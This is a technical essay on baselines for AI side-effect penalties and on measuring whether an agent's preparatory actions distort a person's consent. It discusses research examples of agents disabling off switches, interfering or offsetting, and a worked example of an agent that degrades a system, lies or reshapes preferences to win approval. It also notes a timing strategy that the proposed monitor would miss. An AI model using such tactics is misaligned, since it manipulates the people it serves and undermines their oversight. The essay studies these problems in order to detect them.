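# Initial-state and stepwise baselines for judging whether an AI's preparation distorted a person's consent

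## Three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects

An AI agent that needs a person's permission can change the person's situation before asking. To judge whether the change distorted the person's consent, we have to compare their answer with the one they would have given in a baseline situation. The verdict can depend on whether that baseline is the situation at the start, the one that would exist now if the agent had done nothing, or the one just before the agent's latest step.

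Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems faced the same choice earlier and developed most of the vocabulary for it. They define a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent did not need for its objective. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who led several of the central papers, gave the standard example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to cross a room, and it breaks a vase on the direct path although it could have gone around. Nobody told the agent to leave vases alone, and no designer can list everything in a room that ought to stay as it is. The researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on change that a designer could add to any task. Such a penalty has to measure change from some reference point, which they call the baseline.

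### The penalised reward

The work uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which fully describes it at that moment. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. This change depends partly on the action and partly on events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a conveyor belt moving or a person eating. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, possibly at random. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the noop ("no operation") as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The inaction policy takes the noop at every step.

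In their scheme the agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

The term $r$ is the reward for the task. The state $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, an actual or hypothetical situation used for comparison. The deviation measure $d$ quantifies the difference between the present state and the baseline, and the scaling parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

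Irreversible changes carry a penalty instead of being banned because some tasks require them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a ban would prevent this. With a suitable $\beta$, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

The agent receives this penalty at every step, so it can be penalized repeatedly for a lasting difference from the baseline. These repeated penalties gave some of the agents in the experiments a reason to undo their own work.

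Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the same scheme of baseline, deviation measure and scale covers most penalties in the literature. A researcher can therefore change one part, hold the others fixed, and see which part causes a given fault.

### The three baseline states

Let $s_t^{(k)}$ be the state at step $t$ if the agent acts as it did for the first $k$ steps and takes the noop from then on.

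The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, is the world as it was when someone switched the agent on. Earlier work on safe exploration, which tried to keep a learning agent from doing things it could not reverse, used this baseline. It needs no hypothetical, since the starting state existed and a designer can record it. But it causes problems when the world changes by itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) pointed out in *Conservative Agency* that a penalty measured from $s_0$ can count the movement of a clock's hands against the agent.

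The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start: $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$. The clock's hands move in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for their movement. But nobody can observe this baseline, so someone has to predict it, and the prediction has to cover a longer period with every step.

The stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The baseline still includes the effects of everything the agent did before then.

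Suppose an agent has just taken its fifth action, and the resulting world is compared with a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the world before the first action. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be after five noops. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be after the agent's first four actions and then one noop. The two inaction baselines are the same after a single action, and the initial inaction baseline is the same as the starting state if only the agent's actions change the world.

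Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed the comparison with inaction in 2017, used "doing nothing" to mean that nobody ever turned the agent on. In the later papers, it means that the agent is present but takes noops (actions that do nothing). Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The difference hardly matters in a gridworld (a small grid of squares on which a simulated agent moves), but it might matter around people, because they behave differently when they know that a system is running.

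Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody had already arranged things well. The initial-inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise-inaction baseline assumes that those processes keep readjusting to whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues wanted this last baseline to allow for the responses of other agents, including humans, so whatever people have had to adjust to counts as normal one step later.

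### Deviation measures

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. For this, Krakovna and colleagues count the steps $N$ that the agent needs to get from a state $x$ to a state $y$ under a policy $\pi$, and define the reachability of $y$ from $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1 or slightly less, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in the target state and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The unreachability measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so one broken vase gets the same penalty as a hundred.

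Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states and not just the baseline state. For each state $x$ it takes the reachability that the agent has lost compared with the baseline,

$$L(x) = \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x)\big)$$

and the deviation $d_{RR}$ is the sum of these losses over all states, divided by the number of states.

Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, and each of those states adds to the sum. Breaking a second vase adds more. States that have become easier to reach add nothing, because the formula sets negative terms to zero.

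Attainable utility, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, and the measure records how far the agent's ability to earn each of them has moved. In the notation of the 2018 paper,

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$ onward. The auxiliary functions need not resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their gridworlds. The absolute value is deliberate. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to reach most goals, and a measure that counted only losses would charge it nothing. Krakovna and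 colleagues later saw this happen: with the initial inaction baseline, the variants that counted only losses disabled the off switch in a test environment, and those that took the absolute difference left it alone.

### Why the stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts

Unlike the other two baselines, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end and break two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both the present state and the baseline state, and only its location differs, so the measured difference is small. One step later, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already on the belt. The vase then breaks in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

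The remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The penalty compares a rollout from the present state, in which the vase travels along the belt and breaks, with one from the baseline state, in which the vase never gets onto the belt. The penalty therefore applies when the agent takes the action that caused the difference.

There are two ways to do the comparison. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later time step, which is easy to compute but leaves out whatever happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues sum over all later steps. They replace the value $V_x$ of a state (its reachability of $x$, say, or its attainable reward) with a rollout value

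$$RV_x(\tilde{s}_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(\tilde{s}_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $\tilde{s}_t$ is either the present state or the baseline state. The weights shrink with distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a permanent loss that begins two steps ahead enters at 98% of its size, and one that begins a hundred steps ahead at about 37%. So the sum covers slow effects, at a discount.

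An off-switch example from Turner and colleagues shows how much a comparison can miss without rollouts. An agent will be permanently shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, the value of this reward is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it takes a noop, the value is still $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, since it could disable the switch at the next step. The gap is exactly 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a gap of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Their version without a predictive model failed the off-switch test because it relied on the one-step comparison.

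Rollouts are only as accurate as the model that produces them. The model only has to predict what happens from each state when the agent does nothing, not the effects of everything the agent might do, but even that is hard outside a simulation.

### The Sushi and Vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues then tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, a basic method in which the agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it as it learns. Each agent ran for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes and then stayed at 0. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a score that the agent never observes,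 with 1 for the behaviour the designer wants and 0 for the behaviour the environment was built to expose. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

$\beta$ was chosen using this hidden score, so a penalty that scores 0 did no better at any other setting on the grid, which is strong evidence against it. A penalty that scores 1 succeeded at some setting, but a real designer couldn't see the score and would have to find that setting another way.

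The Sushi environment is a small conveyor-belt restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each action the agent takes, and a human at the end of the belt eats the dish if it arrives. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, regardless of what happens to the sushi. On its way, it can step into the dish's square and knock the dish off the belt, or it can take another route of the same length that leaves the dish alone.

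With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 because the agents took the sushi off the belt. The sushi is uneaten in the starting state. Once the human eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and is penalized for that loss even though it didn't cause it. Removing the dish keeps those states available. This behavior is interference, in which the agent stops changes it did not cause to keep the world close to the baseline. Both inaction baselines scored close to 1, because the human eats the sushi in the hypothetical world too. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route.

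The two routes are equally long, so the agents lost nothing by interfering, and even a slight incentive was enough to make them do it. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive exists but gives little evidence of how strong it is. In Sushi, the agent with the unreachability measure did not interfere even with the starting-state baseline, but only because it can never return to the exact starting configuration, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld.

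In the Vase environment, a vase rides on a similar belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The initial inaction baseline failed here. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the baseline contains a broken vase. After the rescue, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they are in the baseline, and a discounted measure penalizes the agent slightly for that distance at every remaining step. Having already collected its reward, the agent avoided this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. This is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own earlier effects so that the world returns to the baseline.

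The result also depended on the deviation measure. Of the eight variants tested with the initial inaction baseline, five produced offsetting. Two undiscounted measures avoided it because they assign no penalty to a reversible action such as lifting a vase, so the agent had no penalty to offset. One variant of attainable utility avoided it some of the time, which the authors attributed to convergence problems. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase where it was safe under all eight variants.

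| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility, none with unreachability | No offsetting |
| Initial inaction | No interference | Offsetting in five of eight variants, mixed result in one |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

The stepwise result follows almost directly from the definition. Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts from that state, so the agent has no continuing penalty to avoid by putting the vase back. Putting it back would itself incur a penalty, because the rollout predicts that the vase would break. The experiment checks that nothing else in the set-up undermines this reasoning.

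A third environment, in which the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner, helped show which part of the penalty causes which fault. The unreachability measure failed there with all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility passed with all three. Insensitivity to the size of an effect therefore comes from the deviation measure. Interference and offsetting come from the baseline, although they may not appear if the measure assigns no penalty to the relevant change.

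On this evidence the stepwise baseline became the preferred choice. Turner and colleagues had introduced it in February 2019, with the example of a robot that rescues a vase from the rubbish, collects its reward and then throws the vase away. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant with summed rollouts in a revised version of their 2018 paper. They claimed only that avoiding these particular faults was a bare minimum, not that the variant solved the problem. In their own results, undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline did as well as the stepwise combinations across the environments. This exception deserved more attention than it got, although the measure penalises only irreversible changes.

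### What became of the choice after 2020

The consensus in favour of the stepwise baseline lasted about a year and a half. In July 2020 Krakovna wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that the field considered this baseline the best choice but that it had a fundamental problem. An agent under the stepwise baseline has no incentive to stop a harmful process it has already started, such as a car's approach to a red light. Flo, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, described a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Krakovna suggested either returning to the initial inaction baseline and letting the task reward discourage harmful offsetting, or restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward.

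Three months later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, made the reversal formal and recommended initial inaction over stepwise. They also replaced the sushi dish with a definition. Take away the task reward, so that only the auxiliary reward (the part that is supposed to prevent side effects) remains. Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always taking the noop, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total auxiliary reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the starting state. An interference incentive exists if for some policy

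$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

If an agent with no task scores higher by interfering than by doing nothing, the penalty is flawed.

The smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and cannot move back, but the agent can hold it in $x_0$. If the auxiliary reward is for being able to carry out possible future tasks, the agent gets more reward by holding the world in $x_0$ whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that a future task will require $x_0$ or $x_1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent lets the world move only if a future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require $x_1$ as $x_0$. Any rule that rewards keeping options open, including those that would have closed anyway, therefore makes the agent interfere almost by default.

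The paper's remedy was to filter the future tasks through the initial inaction baseline, so that the agent gains nothing from preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a version of Sushi in which the interfering route was the longer one, agents without the filter interfered once per episode and agents with it never did. With a neural network that approximated the values, the figures were 0.64 without the filter and 0.05 with it. This time the authors chose $\beta$ without looking at side effects. They took the highest value on their grid that still let the agent do its task (or come within 10% of full reward, for the neural network), which makes the result more convincing than the tuning of 2018. But the proof that the filter removes interference covers only deterministic environments. If a human walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave the human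 alone in those cases and the vase alone in the others, and a baseline that averages over both does not separate them. The authors could fix this in a simulator by holding the random numbers constant, but they did not know how to do it outside one, where an agent would often have to deal with human behaviour.

On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna said that she was no longer very enthusiastic about the Vase test. In its first version, the agent had repeatedly put the vase on the belt and taken it off to collect more reward, and she had prevented this with a layout change that she called a hack. She now thought that a better reward function, one that gives a reward in every state where the vase is intact, would remove the offsetting. She had given up the stepwise baseline because it also rules out useful offsetting, such as closing a door that the agent had to open. She had no good answer when asked what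 should replace it. Lindner and colleagues, writing the same year, were not satisfied with either inaction baseline and called for a new one. They added that inaction is a poor reference point when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

*Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, restated the three baselines, calling the stepwise one "future inaction", and sketched a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps and the plan is compared with inaction over that whole window. Within the window, this works like initial inaction, including the offsetting, but it still misses effects that arrive later. The review described some offsetting over a short period as tolerable and often useful, but warned of a danger over long periods, because other people may already have made decisions that rely on the change.

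Much of the applied work still compares one action at a time. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019: it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for a single action, and it does not penalize doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty similar to attainable utility to coding agents and measure it from a default action, such as deferring or doing nothing, that they assign separately in each state. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if its results for things like ledgers, permissions or sent messages differ from those of a null action and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse them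 alone. Convenience probably explains much of this preference, because the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, whereas initial inaction requires a record of how long the agent has been running and a prediction that covers all of that time.

Other recent work uses different reference points. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baselines used in the side-effects literature to measure and limit an agent's impact from a reference value for judging how well the agent performs. For the reference value, it cites a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that uses an agent that always delegates to the human. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what an agent did with what the user had authorised, rather than with a hypothetical world. Across 201 office tasks and 11 frontier models, 15.2% of runs contained unauthorised side effects, as did 12.8% of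 the runs in which the agent reached its goal. This is a sensible test for an agent that oversteps its permission, but it takes the permission as given. An agent that first rearranged the user's circumstances and then obtained their consent could stay within the authorised boundary throughout.

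## Measuring whether preparation changed a person's answer

To detect an agent that rearranges a person's circumstances before asking for consent, we have to measure how much its earlier conduct changed the person's answer. This measurement requires four terms that the side-effects research did not need.

A consent constraint is a rule that an agent may take certain actions only after a person has said yes. Developers can enforce it in ordinary code. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes hard-coded gates around particular actions that leave the rest of the agent's reasoning flexible. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents, found that the main alternative to constant permission requests in commercial products was a guardrail that itself relies on AI, which users cannot always control.

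A request occurs when the agent proposes one of the restricted actions and the person answers. That answer matters a lot even when people have set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, and when the agent asked, they approved many actions that went beyond what they had originally asked for.

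An action is preparatory if the agent takes it before a request and it changes the situation in which the person answers. This holds even if the consent constraint does not cover the action or the agent does not intend the effect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that discloses the user's address while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails, and by the time the agent reaches another restaurant that the user might have preferred, it has already disclosed the address.

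The fallback position is what the person is left with if they refuse. It includes everything the agent has already done, so refusal is not a return to the starting point. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a related point about approval prompts. The reviewer has to judge the pending action in light of earlier steps, but conventional prompts describe the action only partially and omit both the original restriction and the action's connection to those steps. The paper recommends that a prompt repeat the restriction word for word and state the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps. This would help a reviewer notice that a series of permitted steps is about to produce a forbidden result, but it would not restore anything the agent had already taken away.

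### The records example

Suppose a firm keeps its records on system A. Keeping them there is worth 10 to the owner, and having them on system B would be worth 7. An AI agent earns a reward for moving the records to B. It needs the owner's consent to move them, but it can do maintenance on A without asking. At step 1 it degrades A, say by cutting its memory, so that keeping the records there is worth only 4. At step 2 it waits. At step 3 it asks, "May I move the records to system B?"

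Let $f$ be the value of the owner's fallback position, which here is the value of system A at the moment of the request. The owner usually picks the better option, but not always:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(7-f))}$$

The probability of a yes is 0.05 at a fallback of 10, 0.88 at 5 and 0.95 at 4. At a fallback of 7, the owner has no reason to prefer either system and says yes half the time.

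By degrading A first, the agent makes the owner twenty times as likely to agree. The owner is right to agree at that point, because B is better than what is left of A. But the owner ends up with 6.9 on average, instead of the 9.9 they would have had if the agent had asked honestly.

The consent constraint gives the agent its motive to damage system A. An agent that could move the records without asking would do so, leaving the owner with 7 and system A intact. In this example, requiring consent only for the move leaves the owner slightly worse off than having no constraint. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward tends to depend on what they do. A consent constraint makes that dependence as direct as possible, since the agent gets nothing unless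 the owner says yes.

### Putting the same request in both situations

Distortion is the change in the probability of a yes when the same request is put in the actual situation and not in the baseline situation. With $q$ for the request, $s_t$ for the actual situation and $s'_t$ for the baseline,

$$D = P(\text{yes}\mid s_t, q) - P(\text{yes}\mid s'_t, q)$$

This is a deviation measure like relative reachability or attainable utility, but it measures only the person's answer. A positive value means the actual situation makes a yes more likely than the baseline would, and a negative value means it makes a yes less likely.

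The definition differs from the side-effects research only in its baseline, where the agent does nothing except make the request. Asking is an action, so an agent that strictly followed the inaction policy would never ask, and the baseline would contain no answer to compare with the real one. Counting the missing answer as a no would make the distortion equal to the probability of a yes in the actual situation, whatever the agent had done beforehand. An honest request for something the person badly wants would score 0.95, and so would the request that follows the sabotage of system A. Penalizing that score would teach the agent to avoid proposing anything that people are likely to accept.

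The proposed action and its terms also have to be the same in both situations, but the owner should get an accurate description of the circumstances in the baseline. "May I move the records to system B?" makes sense whatever state system A is in. "System A keeps failing, so may I move the records?" includes a claim that would be false in a baseline where A works well. If we kept that claim, the owner might believe it, which would raise the baseline probability of agreement and hide some of the distortion.

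A single case is not enough to determine either probability, because the person gives only one answer in one situation. Both have to come from a model of how the person decides.

Now suppose system A is either stable at 10 or declining on its own, in which case it will fall to 5 by step 3 if the agent leaves it alone. In both cases, the agent's preparation lowers it to 4. Without preparation, the agent waits through the first two steps and asks at step 3.

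| System A | Preparation | Fallback at the request | P(yes) | Distortion against starting state | Distortion against initial inaction | Distortion against stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No | 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable | Yes | 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Declining | No | 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Declining | Yes | 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0 |

Every entry is the owner's actual probability of a yes minus the probability at the baseline fallback, rounded after the subtraction. The starting-state baseline always has a fallback of 10. The initial inaction baseline has a fallback of 10 if A is stable and 5 if A is declining. The stepwise baseline has the same fallback as the actual situation in all four cases, because the damage has already happened by then. So the same yes can have a distortion of 0.91, 0.07 or 0, depending on the baseline.

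Distortion also differs from damage, because the curve is steepest where the owner is undecided. A small loss there can raise the probability of a yes more than a large loss elsewhere. Lowering the fallback from 7.5 to 6.5 raises that probability by 0.24, while lowering it from 10 to 9 raises it by 0.07. If the agent had lowered A from 20 to 11, the owner would have lost 9, but the distortion would be only 0.02 because the owner would almost certainly still refuse. A system that monitors consent would therefore have to record the loss separately.

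### Changing what refusal costs, or what the person believes and wants

The agent could have made a yes just as likely without touching system A. Suppose A is still worth 10, but the agent tells the owner that it is failing, and the owner then believes it is worth only 4. The owner decides based on that belief, so the probability of a yes is again 0.95. Or suppose the agent spends weeks praising a feature that only B has, until the owner cares about little else and values the unchanged A at 4. The distortion in both cases is 0.91 when measured against the starting state or initial inaction, the same as when the agent degraded A.

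Mandava and Millum (2013) drew this distinction in medical ethics in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*. They divided the ways of getting someone to agree to something into those that alter the person's options and those that alter the person's perception of them, meaning beliefs and preferences. Their example of *circumstantial manipulation*, which works through the options, is a man who invites a friend to an expensive restaurant and deliberately leaves his wallet at home. When the bill arrives, the friend may understand every relevant fact, and paying may be the most reasonable thing to do, but he wouldn't have come if he had known. The degraded records system has the same structure.

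In their opening case, the preparation influences the person instead. A doctor is recruiting too slowly for a trial, and a colleague advises him to have a nurse bring patients to his office, make them wait, and then ask them himself from behind his desk in a white coat, since these patients don't like to say no to doctors. This changes neither the terms of the trial nor what the patient would be left with after refusing.

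Lying about A and damaging A call for different remedies. If the agent has lied, the truth restores the owner's original choice, and even an owner who refuses without learning the truth keeps a system worth 10. If the agent has damaged A, an owner who knows its exact condition still has to choose between 4 and 7. Knowing that the agent cut A's memory can help, because the owner can then refuse and demand the memory back, which makes refusal worth up to 10 again. Hiding the cause keeps the value of refusing low, because an owner who thinks A wore out by itself doesn't know to make that demand.

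When the agent uses both channels, there is no unique way to divide the distortion between them. Suppose the agent lowers the fallback A from 10 to 6 and persuades the owner that it is 5, producing a distortion of 0.83. The false belief accounts for 0.15 of this if we count the real damage first, but only 0.07 if we count the belief first, because a one-point change has less effect when A is still good. The total is the same either way, but a rule that punished only deception would have to specify the order.

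Distortion does not separate legitimate from illegitimate influence either. If the agent leaves A alone and improves B from 7 to 13, the owner says yes with a probability of 0.95 and the distortion is again 0.91, though most people would call that a better offer. Distortion can be just as high if A has a serious hidden fault and the agent truthfully reports it. Mandava and Millum hold that honest persuasion and offers respect a person's autonomy and that manipulation and coercion do not, but the probability of a yes does not show which kind of influence the agent used. A high distortion is a reason to check whether the agent lowered the fallback position, improved the offer, or made the owner's beliefs more or less accurate.

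Mandava and Millum also separate the wrongness of an influence from the validity of the consent. They consider all manipulation wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, but they conclude that only deception about the act itself invalidates the consent it produces. On their view, the owner of a secretly degraded system may have been wronged and still have given valid consent, if they understood what they were agreeing to. That seems too lenient when the agent wants the yes in order to have permission to go ahead, because an agent that can obtain valid consent by damaging the alternative has little reason to respect a refusal.

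The choice of moment is a harder case. Mandava and Millum imagine someone who wants a colleague, Sebastian, to give to charity and knows that he will give only if other people are watching. On their account, asking him in the break room when he is there anyway is acceptable, but luring him there with a false promise of cake is not. The distortion formula gives a similar result with the initial inaction baseline. It holds the time of the request fixed, so an agent that merely waits until a declining system A has reached 5 gets a distortion of 0. This gap is fairly harmless among colleagues, but an agent that could predict when each of thousands of people is most likely to give in would have an effective strategy that the formula never detects.

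### When the agent can change what the person wants

The value of a fallback position depends on the person's preferences, and an agent that talks to someone every day may change those too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthy and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has meanwhile learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her, it may have helped produce the permission it now receives.

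To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extended the usual model of reinforcement learning so that the person's preferences can change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but it replaces the single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything internal to the person that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

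They then asked what influence is relative to, and answered with an inaction baseline. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the path that the person's reward function takes over $H$ steps, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the inaction policy. The natural reward evolution is the distribution over these paths under inaction, $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A policy $\pi$ influences the reward if

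$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it does so. Since the agent does nothing from the first step onwards, this is the initial inaction baseline applied to a person's preferences. Intent plays no part in it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to shift the person's preferences away from their natural course, the objective still counts as creating an incentive for influence, although nothing in the training rewards the shift.

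This definition only partly overlaps with the distortion formula. The agent can degrade system A without changing the owner's preferences, and a monitor that used only the definition would then report no influence. Conversely, an agent that gets the owner interested in opera has influenced the owner's preferences without affecting the answer about the records.

One of their illustrations shows how an agent can use the first channel to reach the second. A robot shares a kitchen with a person who can deliver either plates or onions. The person's taste for onions, $\theta$, moves halfway towards 1 with each onion delivered and halves with each plate. The person can deliver three onions in the time it takes to deliver one plate, so a robot that maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment gains if the person comes to prefer onions. The robot blocks the plates, and the person, who also cares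 about the score, delivers onions instead. Starting from a taste of 0, three onions bring it to 0.875. By then the person would choose onions without the obstruction, and a snapshot of their options would show nothing wrong.

#### Judging by the initial preferences

An obvious safeguard is to ignore every later change and judge the agent's conduct by the preferences that the person had at the beginning. Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective,

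$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where the parameter stays at $\theta_0$ throughout. The hope is that an agent which gets no credit for satisfying altered preferences won't try to alter them. They found three things wrong with it.

The initial reward objective can lock a person into the state they start in. In the main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He never wants to see them in his natural state, but always does as a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts in his natural state, the objective leads the system to leave him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it leads the system to keep him one, and to pull him back if he loses interest. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state may restate the preference to stay there. Similarly, the kitchen robot under this objective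 stops a person who cares only about plates from ever putting an onion in the pot, since one onion might change their mind.

An assistant optimising the objective can also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life. The assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one if it goes by his initial preferences, even though doing so replaces those preferences with an aversion to poetry.

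The same case shows the third fault. As a poet, Derek rates each step at −10, but the objective leaves those ratings out. The example would work with any negative number, so a policy that is optimal under the initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad under the person's later ones.

Asking whether the person would have agreed at the start is a usable test of whether their answer changed, but it is a poor instruction to give an agent. An agent that optimises for the original answer has a reason to prevent the person from reconsidering.

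Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows the optimal behaviour for five of them in the two cases above, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
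| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have at that step under inaction | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, which must evolve as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Bob's case shows why real-time reward is risky. The first exposure lowers the system's total reward by 100, because Bob still hates it, but each later one adds 100, so influencing him increases total reward if the horizon is longer than two steps. The natural shifts reward uses the inaction baseline, which avoids lock-in when preferences would have changed anyway, but it fails with Derek because he would have kept wanting to be a poet. Comparing preferences with their natural course is therefore not enough to prevent influence.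 The constrained objective prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples inaction is then the only optimal policy, so the objective would rule out a tutor or therapy chatbot whose purpose is to change people.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings, and that influence on preferences is natural, unavoidable and not bad in itself. ParetoUD does have a built-in bias toward inaction. It compares every policy with inaction, which can't do worse than itself, so inaction always passes the test, however few alternatives do. Distortion is less prone to this bias because the request appears in both of the situations being compared. An agent that asks without preparing anything scores 0 against initial inaction, the same as if it had never asked, so a limit on distortion still allows it to make proposals.

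Carroll and colleagues also examined whether a shorter planning horizon would remove the incentive. An agent can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon to work, and in the records example it needs three steps for the damage at step 1 to produce a yes at step 3. With a horizon of two, it would have no reason to degrade A. But a short horizon still allows quick forms of influence and keeps the agent from accounting for their later harm. Their example is clickbait, which raises engagement at once and loses the user's trust afterwards. The equivalent here would be a false claim in the request itself, which needs no preparation.

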